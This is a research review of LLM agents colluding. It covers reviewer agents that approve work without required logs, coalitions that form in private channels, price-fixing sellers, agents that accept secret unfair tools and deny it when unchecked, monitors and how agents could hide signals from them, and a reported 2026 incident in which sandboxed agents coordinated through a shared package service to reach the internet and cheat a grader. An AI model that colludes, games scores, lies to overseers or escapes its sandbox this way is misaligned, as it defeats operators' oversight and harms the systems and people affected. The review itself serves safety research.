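Collusion began in three ways, and the most common one varied by model. In 90% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's runs, the agents openly agreed that, since the full logs would not fit, both would accept and collect the 20 points. In 62.5% of GPT-5.6 Luna's runs, one agent tried accepting without the log and earned the reward, and the other then lowered its own standard. In 68% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs, each agent privately concluded that it could ignore the rule.

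Two agents collude explicitly when they openly agree to approve each other's work unread, and tacitly when one follows the other's lead. The behavior is harder to classify when neither happens, because two copies of one model that receive the same feedback may simply draw the same conclusion from it, much as two copies can misread the same date.

### Why obeying the rule costs points

Suppose an agent has no log and its partner's work is correct with probability p. The agent earns 10 points for accepting correct work or rejecting incorrect work. Accepting therefore earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting scores higher whenever p is above one half.

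Luo and colleagues put p at about 0.87 for the model they later trained. At that value, an acceptance is worth 8.7 points and a rejection 1.3. Over ten episodes, two agents that always accept can expect about 174 points, while two that always obey the rule can expect about 26.

Each agent does better by accepting its partner's work, whether or not its partner does the same, so the agents need neither promises nor threats. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, an agent keeps a bargain because betrayal would end it. Here, repetition matters because it gives the agents time to learn which choice is better for them.

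The agents seem to do much of this learning in their private reflections. In the released runs of Qwen3.6-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, 98 of 100 agents wrote a reflection that loosened the rule before they first accepted without a log. Agents that were still rejecting switched to accepting in 63.8% of cases after such a reflection, and in 11.4% after any other. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and zero. In one of Luo and colleagues' own runs, the game marked an agent's rejection wrong. The agent then decided to interpret "complete raw-log string" as meaning sufficient evidence, and it accepted in the next episode. Such a reflection may cause the next verdict, or it may only record a decision the agent was already reaching.

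An operator might respond by penalising agents for approving bad work. Luo and colleagues worked out how large the penalty would have to be. Give a verdict +1 if it matches the truth and −1 if it doesn't, and subtract a further λ when an agent accepts work that turns out to be wrong. Without the log, the average scores are:

accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p

Accepting scores higher than rejecting as long as λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p). If the partner is right 60% of the time (p = 0.6), a penalty λ above 1 makes rejection the better choice. The penalty has to exceed about 11 at p = 0.87, 36 at p = 0.95, and 196 at p = 0.99.

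The threshold rises with ability because the penalty applies only when the accepted work is faulty, and better agents produce faulty work less often. An agent whose partner is right 99 times in 100 is rarely penalized for accepting work, but nearly every rejection counts against it. The operator would also need to know p, which varies from task to task and changes as the agents improve.

The formula shows which verdict earns more reward, but it can't predict which models will collude. Gemma 4's agents were right 86% of the time, so they had about as much reason to accept as the other models' agents, but they colluded in only 14% of episodes.

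### What keeps the habit going

Cahyono let pairs play for reward until both agents had accepted without the log in two episodes, then saved their history and started several new runs from it, each with one change. Because runs from the same history share the same past, a consistent difference between them is good evidence that the change caused it. The experiment used 15 histories for each of three models, mostly on code tasks, with two rounds of messages instead of five. The models were GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, of which only Gemini was in the original study.

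The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with a notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
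| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One fresh agent, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One fresh agent, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Two fresh agents, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| No past chat, no reward | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| No past reflections, no reward | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| No past verdict reasons, no reward | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| No memory at all, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

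The reward was necessary to start the habit, since pairs that never received one never colluded. Removing it had much less effect. When it stopped without notice, the agents' instructions still asked them to maximise it, so they might have assumed that points still counted. Telling them that the reward had ended ruled this out, yet two of the three models continued almost unchanged. One DeepSeek agent noted privately that the reward had ended but that it should still follow the protocol, and then accepted. GPT-6-Luna's drop to 56% was not consistent across histories.

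The agents were not simply repeating their past behavior. In a separate test, Cahyono cut each history back to before the first joint acceptance, when most verdicts had been rejections, and changed the rule to allow approval based on a summary. The agents then accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts.

Cahyono's penalty took 10 points from every acceptance made without the log, whether or not the work was faulty. This makes an acceptance worth 10p − 10 points on average, less than the 10(1 − p) for a rejection whenever p is less than 1. But when the partner's work is correct, a penalised acceptance earns 10 points and loses 10, so it scores zero, the same as a rejection. An agent that went back to rejecting would usually see no improvement, which may be why the unexplained penalty had no reliable effect. An audit message that named the violation worked much better on GPT-6-Luna but only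 slightly on the other two.

Mentioning a fine can reduce compliance. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models a purchasing job under an environmental rule that was expensive to follow. When told only that the law required certified suppliers, Gemini 3 Flash complied in every trial. When it was also told that a small fine was possible but unlikely, its compliance fell to 34%. Five of the twelve models complied in every trial under both conditions. The fine seems to have led some models to treat it as the price of breaking the rule, whereas Cahyono's audit message reminded the agents what the rule was.

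### New partners and partial memories

An operator who catches two agents colluding might replace one of them. Cahyono did this by wiping one agent's memory, and a fresh agent took over under the same name. With the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted work without the log, so the pair never colluded. But the agent that remained still accepted the newcomer's work without the log in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. The GPT-6-Luna agent's rate stayed at 73% when it was told that its partner was new.

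If the reward continued, the newcomer usually learned the same habit. Collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. Pairs of new DeepSeek agents colluded so quickly that replacing one with an experienced agent could hardly speed up the process.

Bringing in a different model slowed this in some pairings but did not prevent it. Collusion returned in 69 of 90 mixed runs, but in only 13 of 30 when the two models were GPT-6-Luna and Gemini. According to earlier work that Cahyono cites, pricing programs that learn by trial and error stop colluding when they meet a new rival, because each has adapted to one particular partner. The language models had instead learned that a summary is good enough, which they could apply to any partner.

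Wiping both agents' memories ended collusion in every model, but the effect of removing only part of the memory varied by model. GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding completely once its past messages were removed, while DeepSeek continued whichever part Cahyono removed. Deleting the private reflections had little effect on any of the three models, so even if reflections lead agents to start colluding, the agents don't need them to continue.

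In a small pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that remembered only their last five episodes stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. Ten episodes after the reward ended, agents with a full history still colluded in 72% of episodes.

Wiping memory also erases what a coder or tester has learned about the job, and the wipe can be incomplete. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), models without any memory tool passed a harmful goal to a later session through the file system.

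Cahyono's figures probably overstate how persistent the habit is, because the experiment followed only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes. Persistence also depends on the type of task. In a pilot on database searches, again with five GPT-6-Luna histories, the notice that the reward had ended cut collusion to 1 episode in 25.

### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

Luo and colleagues left the agents' memory and incentives alone and changed the model itself. They trained Qwen3.6-27B by reinforcement learning, in which behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. During training the agents saw the same points and feedback as before, but the score that shaped the model depended on evidence:

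- If the full log arrived, a correct verdict scored +1 and a wrong one −1.
- If it did not arrive, rejecting scored 0 and accepting scored −1.

Without the log, rejecting scores one point more than accepting for any value of p, so nobody has to choose a penalty size. An agent that rejects everything also earns less than it could, because a correct verdict on a delivered log earns more than a rejection without one. A simple program decided whether the log had arrived by cutting it into 50-character pieces and checking that at least 99% of them appeared word for word in the partner's messages.

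A game contains hundreds of messages, tool calls and reflections, and a single score for all of them would reward an unread approval that happened to occur in a good run. Luo and colleagues therefore scored each action by what it affected. A reflection received the score of the agent's next verdict, a message received the average of both agents' verdict scores, and work on the agent's own task was scored on whether the agent's answer was correct.

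After four rounds of training, an agent whose own work wasn't scored solved 80.8% of its tasks and colluded in 25.0% of episodes, compared with 86.7% and 8.3% under the full method. Teaching an agent to review strictly can evidently make it worse at its own tasks.

After 192 training games of six episodes each, the researchers tested the model on ten new task sequences, each with the original ten episodes. Collusion fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%, while the share of tasks solved fell only slightly, from 87.0% to 86.5%. The improvement persisted when they reworded the rule and when they halved or doubled the message limit.

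The trained agents still wrote reflections that loosened the rule, though less often. After seeing a rejection marked wrong, the original model wrote one in 78% of cases and the trained model in 32%. The trained model then acted on such a reflection 9% of the time, compared with 72% for the original model.

The trained model still accepted work when it received the full log, so it had not simply learned to reject. Luo and colleagues checked this in games without the tight message limit, where the full log could get through. When it arrived, the trained model accepted in 92.3% of cases and the original in 92.0%. Acceptances of correct work that were based on a complete log rose from 40.5% to 50.5% of verdicts, while acceptances without one fell from 47.5% to 33.0%.

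After training, reviewers rejected 70.4% of faulty work across all games, up from 25.0%, but most of that gain comes from games in which the log couldn't arrive and the trained model rejected nearly everything. Where the log could be sent, the published percentages imply that the share rose only from about 31% (8 of 26 faulty pieces) to about 46% (13 of 28). The trained reviewers waited for the log more often, but still approved about half of the faulty work.

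The scoring partly explains this, because the program checks that a log arrived but cannot detect whether the reviewer examined it. If its partners are right 87% of the time, an agent that accepts every delivered log unread still scores 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74 on average, not far below the maximum of 1.

The method also needs a log that agents can't forge. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, some agents forged their own tool records. Luo and colleagues suggest signed tool outputs or logs that nobody can edit. They trained only one model and tested it only in pairs. Their method would not fit a rule whose evidence takes judgement to assess, such as "approve only if the design is sound".

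### A sensible response to an unworkable rule?

An operator is unlikely to want sound work rejected ten times in a row. A human reviewer who could never obtain the log might reasonably decide that the rule's author really wanted a good summary. On this view, the agents in the experiments were coping with a bad rule, and "collusion" is the wrong word for what they did.

People in institutions do much the same. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) cites a 2002 US Army War College study which found that company commanders had 256 days available for 297 days of required training. Units that could not complete it all, and could seldom say so, did some of the training properly and only reported the rest as done.

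Cahyono's strongest support for this view comes from repairing the channel. Cahyono notified the agents that they could now send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. If the two had formed an alliance, the reviewer might have let its partner's faults through. But former colluders went back to reviewing once they could, accepting the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases for GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 for DeepSeek and 2 of 45 for Gemini. Agents with wiped memories accepted none.

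A pilot with GPT-6-Luna supports the same conclusion. When an auditor asked the agents whether the log had arrived, none of them lied, although an honest answer lost their partner 10 points. When the partner admitted that its work might be wrong, they approved it in only 2 of 27 cases. With no messages to go on, they approved the work in 4 of 60 verdicts, so they generally needed some evidence. These results show no sign of a general pact against the operator.

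The objection that the rule is unworkable explains less well why agents accept work without the log when they could have it. In Luo and colleagues' games with room for the log, the original model accepted without it in 47.5% of its verdicts. That figure counts some logs as missing because their format had changed slightly, but the rate is still 35% under a more lenient check.

The summaries were not a good substitute for the log. When the log could not be sent, the untrained agents accepted 21 of 26 faulty pieces of work (81%) and 124 of 174 sound ones (71%). These counts are derived from the same published percentages. A reviewer judging sensibly from summaries should have accepted faulty work less often than sound work. The numbers are small, but they provide no evidence that the agents could tell the two apart.

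They also limit what the repaired channel proves. Cahyono's reviewers caught nearly all the planted faults, while Luo and colleagues' untrained model missed most of the mistakes its partner made naturally, even with room for the log. The models and tasks differ, and not every log arrived. But planted faults may also be easier to spot than natural mistakes by a copy of the reviewer, because the reviewer can share the misunderstanding that caused them.

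Whether the behaviour counts as collusion depends mostly on whether the agents coordinated. They broke the operator's rule and gained points by doing so, which meets the rest of the definition whatever they intended. The pairs that bargained openly plainly colluded, but in many others each agent may have picked up the habit on its own. When Luo and colleagues paired an untrained agent with a trained one that nearly always refused to approve its work, the untrained agent still accepted without consulting the log in 69.0% of verdicts, compared with 72.5% when its partner was also untrained. The partner mattered more in Cahyono's experiment, at least for Gemini, whose agents accepted every time with their old partner and 56% of the time with a new one.

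A tester's habit of approving changes without asking for logs is in one respect worse for the payment page than a deal with one coder, because the tester will approve any coder's changes. With a deal, it might still check the other coders' work.

The operator can avoid some of this by writing rules that agents can follow, and by giving them a way to report when they can't follow one. The game had only two verdicts, so a rejection could mean either "this work is wrong" or "I never received the log". A tester that could return a change marked "log missing" would not have to choose between breaking the rule and misjudging its partner's work.

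## Private channels inside a cooperating team

In the approval game, agents earned points by breaking a rule, so they had an obvious reason to collude. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) removed that reason in *COLOSSEUM* by giving a team of agents one shared goal. They then let two members talk in a channel that the others could not read. If such a pair starts to favour itself without being told to, Drexler's condition on communication matters even in teams whose members have no conflict of interest.

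### One goal and divided choices

Each agent in the team controls some of the choices, and a set of local utility functions scores parts of the result. The shared goal is the sum of these scores:

F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

Here x is the complete list of the agents' choices. In the software environment, each agent picks one ticket (a small job, such as writing a test) from a common list, or skips. The team's score rises with the number and priority of the tickets taken. It falls when two agents claim the same ticket, and it falls with the effort the tickets require, which is greater for an agent without the right skills. The agents talk for several rounds before each commits to a choice. In one of two other environments, hospital departments schedule patients and share supplies. In the other, assistants arrange meetings.

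Nakamura and colleagues call a group of two or more agents Δ-collusive if its choices leave the shared score at least Δ below the best one, x*:

F(x*) − F(x) ≥ Δ

In practice they replace x* with what the same team achieves without collusion, since language models rarely find the true optimum. The team's regret is the drop from this baseline. The agents who gained can't be identified from that number, so they also calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more credit the agent could have received by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the coalition's members.

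An invented example illustrates these measures. Agents A, B and C share four tickets, and A and B have a private channel. The table gives the credit each agent would earn, after costs. If two agents claim the same ticket, neither earns anything for it.

| Agent | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | Ticket 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The best division gives ticket 2 to A, ticket 3 to B and ticket 1 to C, for a score of 6 + 6 + 10 = 22. Suppose A and B privately agree to take tickets 1 and 2, and A tells C in the public channel that ticket 4 urgently needs someone. C takes ticket 4 as a result, and the score is 8 + 7 + 2 = 17. The team's regret is 22 − 17 = 5. Neither A nor B could have done better alone, so their own regrets are zero. C could have scored 5 from ticket 3 instead of 2 from ticket 4, so its regret is 3, and the coalition's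 advantage is 3 − 0 = 3.

Now suppose C ignores the advice and takes ticket 3. The score is 20. Compared with the best division, A gains 2, B gains 1 and C loses 5. But C does as well as it can with the tickets left, so its regret and the coalition's advantage are both zero. The coalition's advantage therefore includes losses from misdirecting C but not from taking C's best ticket, which show up only in the team's regret of 2.

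Agents can be partly loyal to their team. Nakamura and colleagues model this with a weight λ, treating a coalition as if it maximised (1 − λ) times the team's score plus λ times its own. In the best division, the team scores 22 and A and B together earn 12. If A and B take tickets 1 and 2 and C takes ticket 3, the team scores 20 and the pair earns 15. Taking those tickets is worthwhile for the pair when 20(1 − λ) + 15λ exceeds 22(1 − λ) + 12λ, which happens when λ is above 0.4. A pair can therefore collude even if it gives the team's score more weight than its own. Collusion is unprompted when the instructions set λ at zero but the agents behave as if it were higher.

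### Does a private channel make teammates collude?

The main experiment ran nineteen models on the same ten task instances, with and without the private channel. The researchers picked the pair at random, kept the instructions identical and presented the channel neutrally. In a further condition, they told the pair to maximise its joint reward. Another model, GPT-5.4, read the messages and rated the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

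| Change from the team without a private channel | Channel only | Channel and instruction to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition's advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 |
| Collusion rating rose by a point or more | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 |

*COLOSSEUM*'s abstract concludes that most models tend to collude when they have a secret channel. For actions, eleven out of nineteen models is weak support for that conclusion. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to move up or down, eleven or more would move up about 32% of the time. Fifteen or more would do so about 1% of the time, so the instruction clearly had an effect. The average change in advantage was +0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, which is compatible with no effect. Nakamura and colleagues make the same point in an appendix, describing unprompted collusion as mainly a matter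 of communication.

The evidence is better for GPT-4.1-mini. In a test with fifty task instances instead of ten, the channel raised the advantage of pairs running on this model by 2.18 (95% interval 0.07 to 4.30). But the researchers chose the model for the longer test because it had already shown a large effect, and they did not repeat the test with others. The effect tended to be weaker in larger models.

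The change in the messages is statistically firmer but small, with an average rise of 0.51 points (0.35 to 0.71). In the simplest of the three prompts behind the ratings, a 2 means "mild coordination that could be normal cooperation". The private channel also gave the pair both secrecy and more room to talk, and the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Giving the pair a second channel that everyone could read would help to separate them.

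### Goals, persuasion and who can talk to whom

The researchers then instructed some agents to collude, to find out what makes a coalition effective. In the hospital environment, one agent, called the provisioner, moves supplies between hospitals, and each of the others runs a department. The table gives regret on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Coalition's instructions | Coalition includes the provisioner | Departments only |
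|---|---|---|
| Gain quietly and preserve the team's score | Team 0.04–0.09; coalition 0.02–0.08 | Team near normal; coalition 0.20–0.32 |
| Gain, whatever happens to the team | Team 0.04–0.09; coalition 0.02–0.08 | Team 0.07–0.19 |
| Damage the team, even at its own expense | Team 0.16–0.30 | Team 0.07–0.20 |

Coalitions that included the provisioner usually gained an advantage, while the team's regret stayed at its normal level. A definition of collusion that requires a drop in the shared score would miss them. Departments without the provisioner had too few options to achieve much, so an operator with limited time for supervision should watch the agent that controls what the others need.

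In tests with the model Kimi K2, a coalition of two agents gained a larger advantage when told simply to maximise their joint reward than when told to deceive and manipulate the other agents.

The researchers also tried three ways of persuading teammates to leave the good tickets alone: presenting a poor choice as helpful advice, claiming to be the organiser, and offering a favour in return. They tested each on three models and three communication patterns, with five runs per combination. In the published averages, misdirection and the claim of authority each lowered the coalition's regret in five of nine combinations, and the traded favour did so in three. Nakamura and colleagues consider misdirection the most consistent tactic. When it failed, it raised regret by at most 1.4 times, compared with up to 2.65 and 2.77 times for the other two. In those failures, both colluders had pursued the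 same attractive ticket.

The meeting environment tested how the communication pattern affects the spread of a lie. When several agents repeated the same false claim about one colleague's availability, the share of agents that believed it rose roughly in line with the number repeating it under most patterns. When each liar targeted a different colleague, belief often stayed low if everyone could message everyone else or if all messages passed through a central agent. In both patterns, no agent was more than two steps from any other, so honest agents could check a claim with its subject or a neighbour. This complicates the case for limiting links between agents, which makes it harder for plotters to find one another but also makes it harder for other agents to detect lies.

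### Collusion on paper

Some coalitions made plans in the private channel and then chose actions that did nothing for them. Nakamura and colleagues call this collusion on paper. Combining the evidence from text and actions gives four cases:

| | Actions favour the pair | Actions do not favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Messages contain a plan to collude | Direct collusion | Collusion on paper |
| Messages look innocent | Hidden collusion | No sign of collusion |

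A plan to collude can fail because the other agents take the good tickets first. The researchers tested this explanation with pairs of Kimi K2 agents by letting the colluders choose before anyone else. This helped the colluders little. They didn't take the better options available to them, so the failure came from their coordination rather than the environment.

Across the nineteen models, the correlation between the change in the collusion rating and the change in the coalition's advantage was −0.24 without the instruction to favour the pair and −0.14 with it. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. An operator who reads only the messages would wrongly treat pairs that sound collusive as successful conspirators, and would overlook pairs whose actions favour each other after an innocent conversation.

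Writing style explains some of the mismatch. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash announced their choices in a line or two, and their rating did not change when they got the private channel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents listed their skills and costs, suggested tickets to each other and received higher ratings. Ratings also depended on the judge, with a smaller model giving lower ratings to the same kind of conversation. When three people rated 36 transcripts, GPT-5.4 agreed with them well on whether collusion had occurred, but less well on whether agents had tried to tamper with or manipulate others.

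Actions, by contrast, don't show why a pair came out ahead. Its members may have exchanged useful facts, had the right skills or been lucky, and only their messages can help to tell these apart. The calculation also needs an explicit score that the operator can split among the agents and a list of the coalition's members. The experimenters had both, but the company with the payment page would probably have neither.

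### When is favouring a partner collusion?

In one private exchange that *COLOSSEUM* presents as unprompted collusion, an agent claims a high-priority task that suits its skills, agrees that its partner should take one that takes less effort, and proposes that they avoid duplicating work. The operator had asked for this. The agents broke no rule by using a channel that the experimenters had given them, and the team's results suffered little. If collusion is a coordinated departure from the operator's rules or goal, as defined earlier, most of this behaviour is ordinary cooperation in private.

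*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) uses a different definition, taken from earlier work by Foxabbott and colleagues, that depends only on who gains and who loses. A group colludes if each member does better than in a baseline and each victim does worse, whatever anyone intended. In the ticket example, A and B collude by this definition even when C takes ticket 3, which seems right, since they took C's best ticket and the team lost 2. But a pair would also count as colluding if their private planning raised the team's score and left a third agent with duller work.

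For a team with a shared goal, the more useful test is whether the pair accepts a loss to the team to benefit itself. A and B do, but two agents that settle who takes which ticket, and would settle it the same way in public, do not. The hospital coalitions with the provisioner are harder to classify because they gained without lowering the total. An operator that cares only about the total has lost nothing, but a hospital that wants every department to have its supplies has reason to object, even though the shared goal doesn't include that aim.

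By this test, the nineteen-model experiment shows that private channels increase the kind of talk that precedes collusion, but not that teammates with identical goals generally act on it.

### Sellers that can see each other's prices

Competing agents have more to gain from a private channel, since each is trying to increase its own reward. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand pricing game, a standard economic model in which sellers of the same product set prices and buyers choose the cheapest. Each seller can take the whole market by slightly undercutting the rest, so competition should push the price down towards cost. Three to eight agents took part, all with the same wholesale price and told to maximise their own profit.

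When the agents had a private back-channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent said that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After the experimenters removed every direct means of communication, the agents still matched one another to the penny, using the public board where they listed their prices.

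Such an arrangement can hold without promises. Suppose n sellers equally share a profit of 1 in each round, and an undercutter takes all of it once before a price war leaves everyone with nothing. If w is the probability of another round, keeping the price high yields (1/n)/(1 − w) on average and undercutting yields 1, so keeping it high is at least as good when w ≥ 1 − 1/n. That threshold is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. More sellers make the arrangement harder to sustain, but even eight can sustain it in a game that is likely to continue. They also need to be able to detect undercutting, which the listings board shows at once.

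Matching prices alone do not prove collusion, because competing sellers would also end up at the same price, close to cost. Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion but gives no profit figures for the version without messages. Copies of one model may also pick the same number without responding to each other. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a code branch the same name. Similarity also does not always help agents cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all settled on one strategy and defected at the same moment.

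Other pricing research also suggests that sellers can coordinate without messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that German petrol margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers, which is higher than Hammond and colleagues' figure for two. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that tacit collusion among language-model sellers becomes more stable when an automatic process rewrites their instructions to increase profit, and that the collusion carries over to new markets. An operator that tunes its agents for results could therefore unintentionally train them to collude.

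Language-model sellers respond to instructions, unlike the simpler pricing programs of earlier research. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that a prompt telling agents to avoid tacit collusion disrupted it, even though the prompt did not explain how to avoid it. Differences between the agents also weakened collusion, but a difference in model size alone did not.

### Accepting an advantage described as unfair

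The agents in these experiments already had a private channel. Zeng and Rudzicz tested whether agents would choose to have one. They had four agents play one of two games and offered one agent a tool, which was either a private channel to a partner of its choice or a private stream of strategic hints for both of them. The offer stated that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. The agent could refuse without penalty, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

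Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every offer. The table shows how often seven of the models accepted the private channel as the description changed.

| Model | Described as unfair | Neutral description | Ethical warning | Warning and possible penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
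| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 95% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 81% | 42% |

Explicit ethical concerns stopped nearly all the larger models. The smallest models mostly ignored these concerns, and threatening them with disqualification or lost points only partly made up for that. Removing the instruction to maximise survival and points had a less consistent effect. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, but it still took the channel every time, and the behaviour of the eight models with downloadable weights did not change.

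A single model that refuses alliances can also protect the others in a mixed team by blocking many of them, at least while the willing agents keep choosing it as a partner. GPT-4.1 always accepted the channel, but only 30% of its alliances started, and only 3% with the hints, because it usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner and Claude declined.

Much of this reassurance disappears when the tool is described neutrally. The neutral description still presented the tool as private and exclusive but left out the words about unfairness and fighting the other players, and both models that had always refused now accepted. They accepted harmless tools with equally neutral descriptions at most 37% of the time, so general agreeableness doesn't explain the change. Anyone trying to corrupt a team would choose the neutral wording. Four newer models behaved similarly. When the offer called the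 channel unfair, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted it 6% of the time, GPT-5.5 10%, Claude Sonnet 5 never and Claude Opus 5 always. With neutral wording, all four accepted it every time.

Accepting a tool is not yet collusion, and an agent might reasonably treat anything the game's designer offers as part of the game. The agents' use of the tool is harder to excuse. In Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game where the next player may challenge a claim about face-down cards, four small models with private channels shared their hands in about 80% of messages and agreed not to challenge each other in 74%. Their rate of challenges fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their score per game rose from 10.3 to 31.8. In the other game, players gather apples and must keep a river clean so that more will grow. The allies' average score did not rise after they got the channel, but the other two players' average fell from 5.5 to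 0.3. The alliance only held the others back, so by a strict before-and-after comparison it does not meet the requirement that colluders gain.

### Closing a channel, or reading it

Closing a private channel removes the easiest way for agents to strike a bargain and to share facts that only one of them knows, such as the cards in its hand. The Liar's Bar alliances depended heavily on such facts, but the pricing agents could see all they needed on the board. The payment page is similar to the pricing game because the coder and the tester can both see the repository. Closing their chat would also make it harder for the tester to explain why a test failed.

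An operator could instead leave the channel open and read it. Nakamura and colleagues tried this with pairs of agents they had instructed to collude. A monitor, running on the same model as the agents, read the private messages and reported any coordination to the whole team, and the coalition's average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. But the researchers had told the monitor to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, harmless or not, so it would probably interrupt a lot of useful planning in a team that nobody had told to collude.

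Reading the agents' messages also works only while they write plainly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents could hide signals in their word choice, the topics they raise, or the size and timing of their bids, and that training them against a message monitor encourages them to find such channels. If they do, an operator has to look for evidence in the models' internal activations or rely on what the agents do.

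The operator can also make lies less useful without restricting messages. In the meeting environment, agents accepted a false claim about a colleague's availability in 8 of 40 cases. When the researchers showed every agent a tamper-proof record of the colleague's true calendar, the figure fell to 0 of 40, although the liars sent about as many messages as before.

Records are also the only dependable way to find out whether a forbidden channel exists. Zeng and Rudzicz asked the four newer models whether they had accepted a secret tool. When an observer could check the record, the agents almost never denied it. When the observer had only their answers, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied it, the two OpenAI models sometimes did, and Claude Opus 5 never did. In 65 of the 72 denials, the agent had chosen to keep the tool. Sonnet 5 also usually denied accepting tools that were open to all players, which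 the other models never did.

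## The agents that joined forces against Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed them. Unlike the agents in the last two sections, they were given neither a partner nor a channel for communicating. OpenAI published two of the three main public accounts on the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. The third is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices going through the agents' records.

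### Separate sandboxes and one shared service

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, each in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. It had switched off the filters that stop its public models from carrying out cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

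Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI connected all the sandboxes to the same package service, an internal store of programs. An agent could leave traces there that others could read. On 12 May, during training, an agent that could not get a file it needed left the first deliberate message, a note asking others to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by late May they were using the notes to help one another reach the internet.

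People at OpenAI saw parts of this. In late May, one team noticed an agent using the board. On 27 June, responders traced an alarm to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board, and resumed the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know that the board existed or why the messages mattered.

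By the end of 8 July, agents had set up two new boards by other means. The busier one began when an agent concluded that its task was impossible and asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

### How separate tasks became one project

Most of these agents had different tasks, and none would score higher because another passed, but they shared an obstacle. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken through the specified weakness, which is more than the 22% of tasks that no model had solved. The difference may arise because OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so an agent could pass some of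 those tasks without using the specified weakness.

Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested how to work out the flag for any task from public information, and another later confirmed that the method worked. According to Redwood researcher Greenblatt's own summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents had a universal cheat within four hours. They could have submitted their flags then and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that a second check, which OpenAI had in fact never implemented, would examine the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way.

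The mistake gave them a common aim. A way to fool the imagined check would work for every task, so one agent's discovery was as useful to hundreds of others as to the agent that made it. These agents lost nothing when another agent passed, whereas sellers who fix prices still compete for the same customers. The agents therefore had no reason to betray one another and no bargain to enforce.

Some agents went further and ran experiments that could ruin their own chances. In one experiment, an agent would set an automatic alarm to send information about the scorer to the board after the agent had submitted its answer and shut down. The agent could not use that information itself, and one agent reasoned that setting the alarm would be altruistic.

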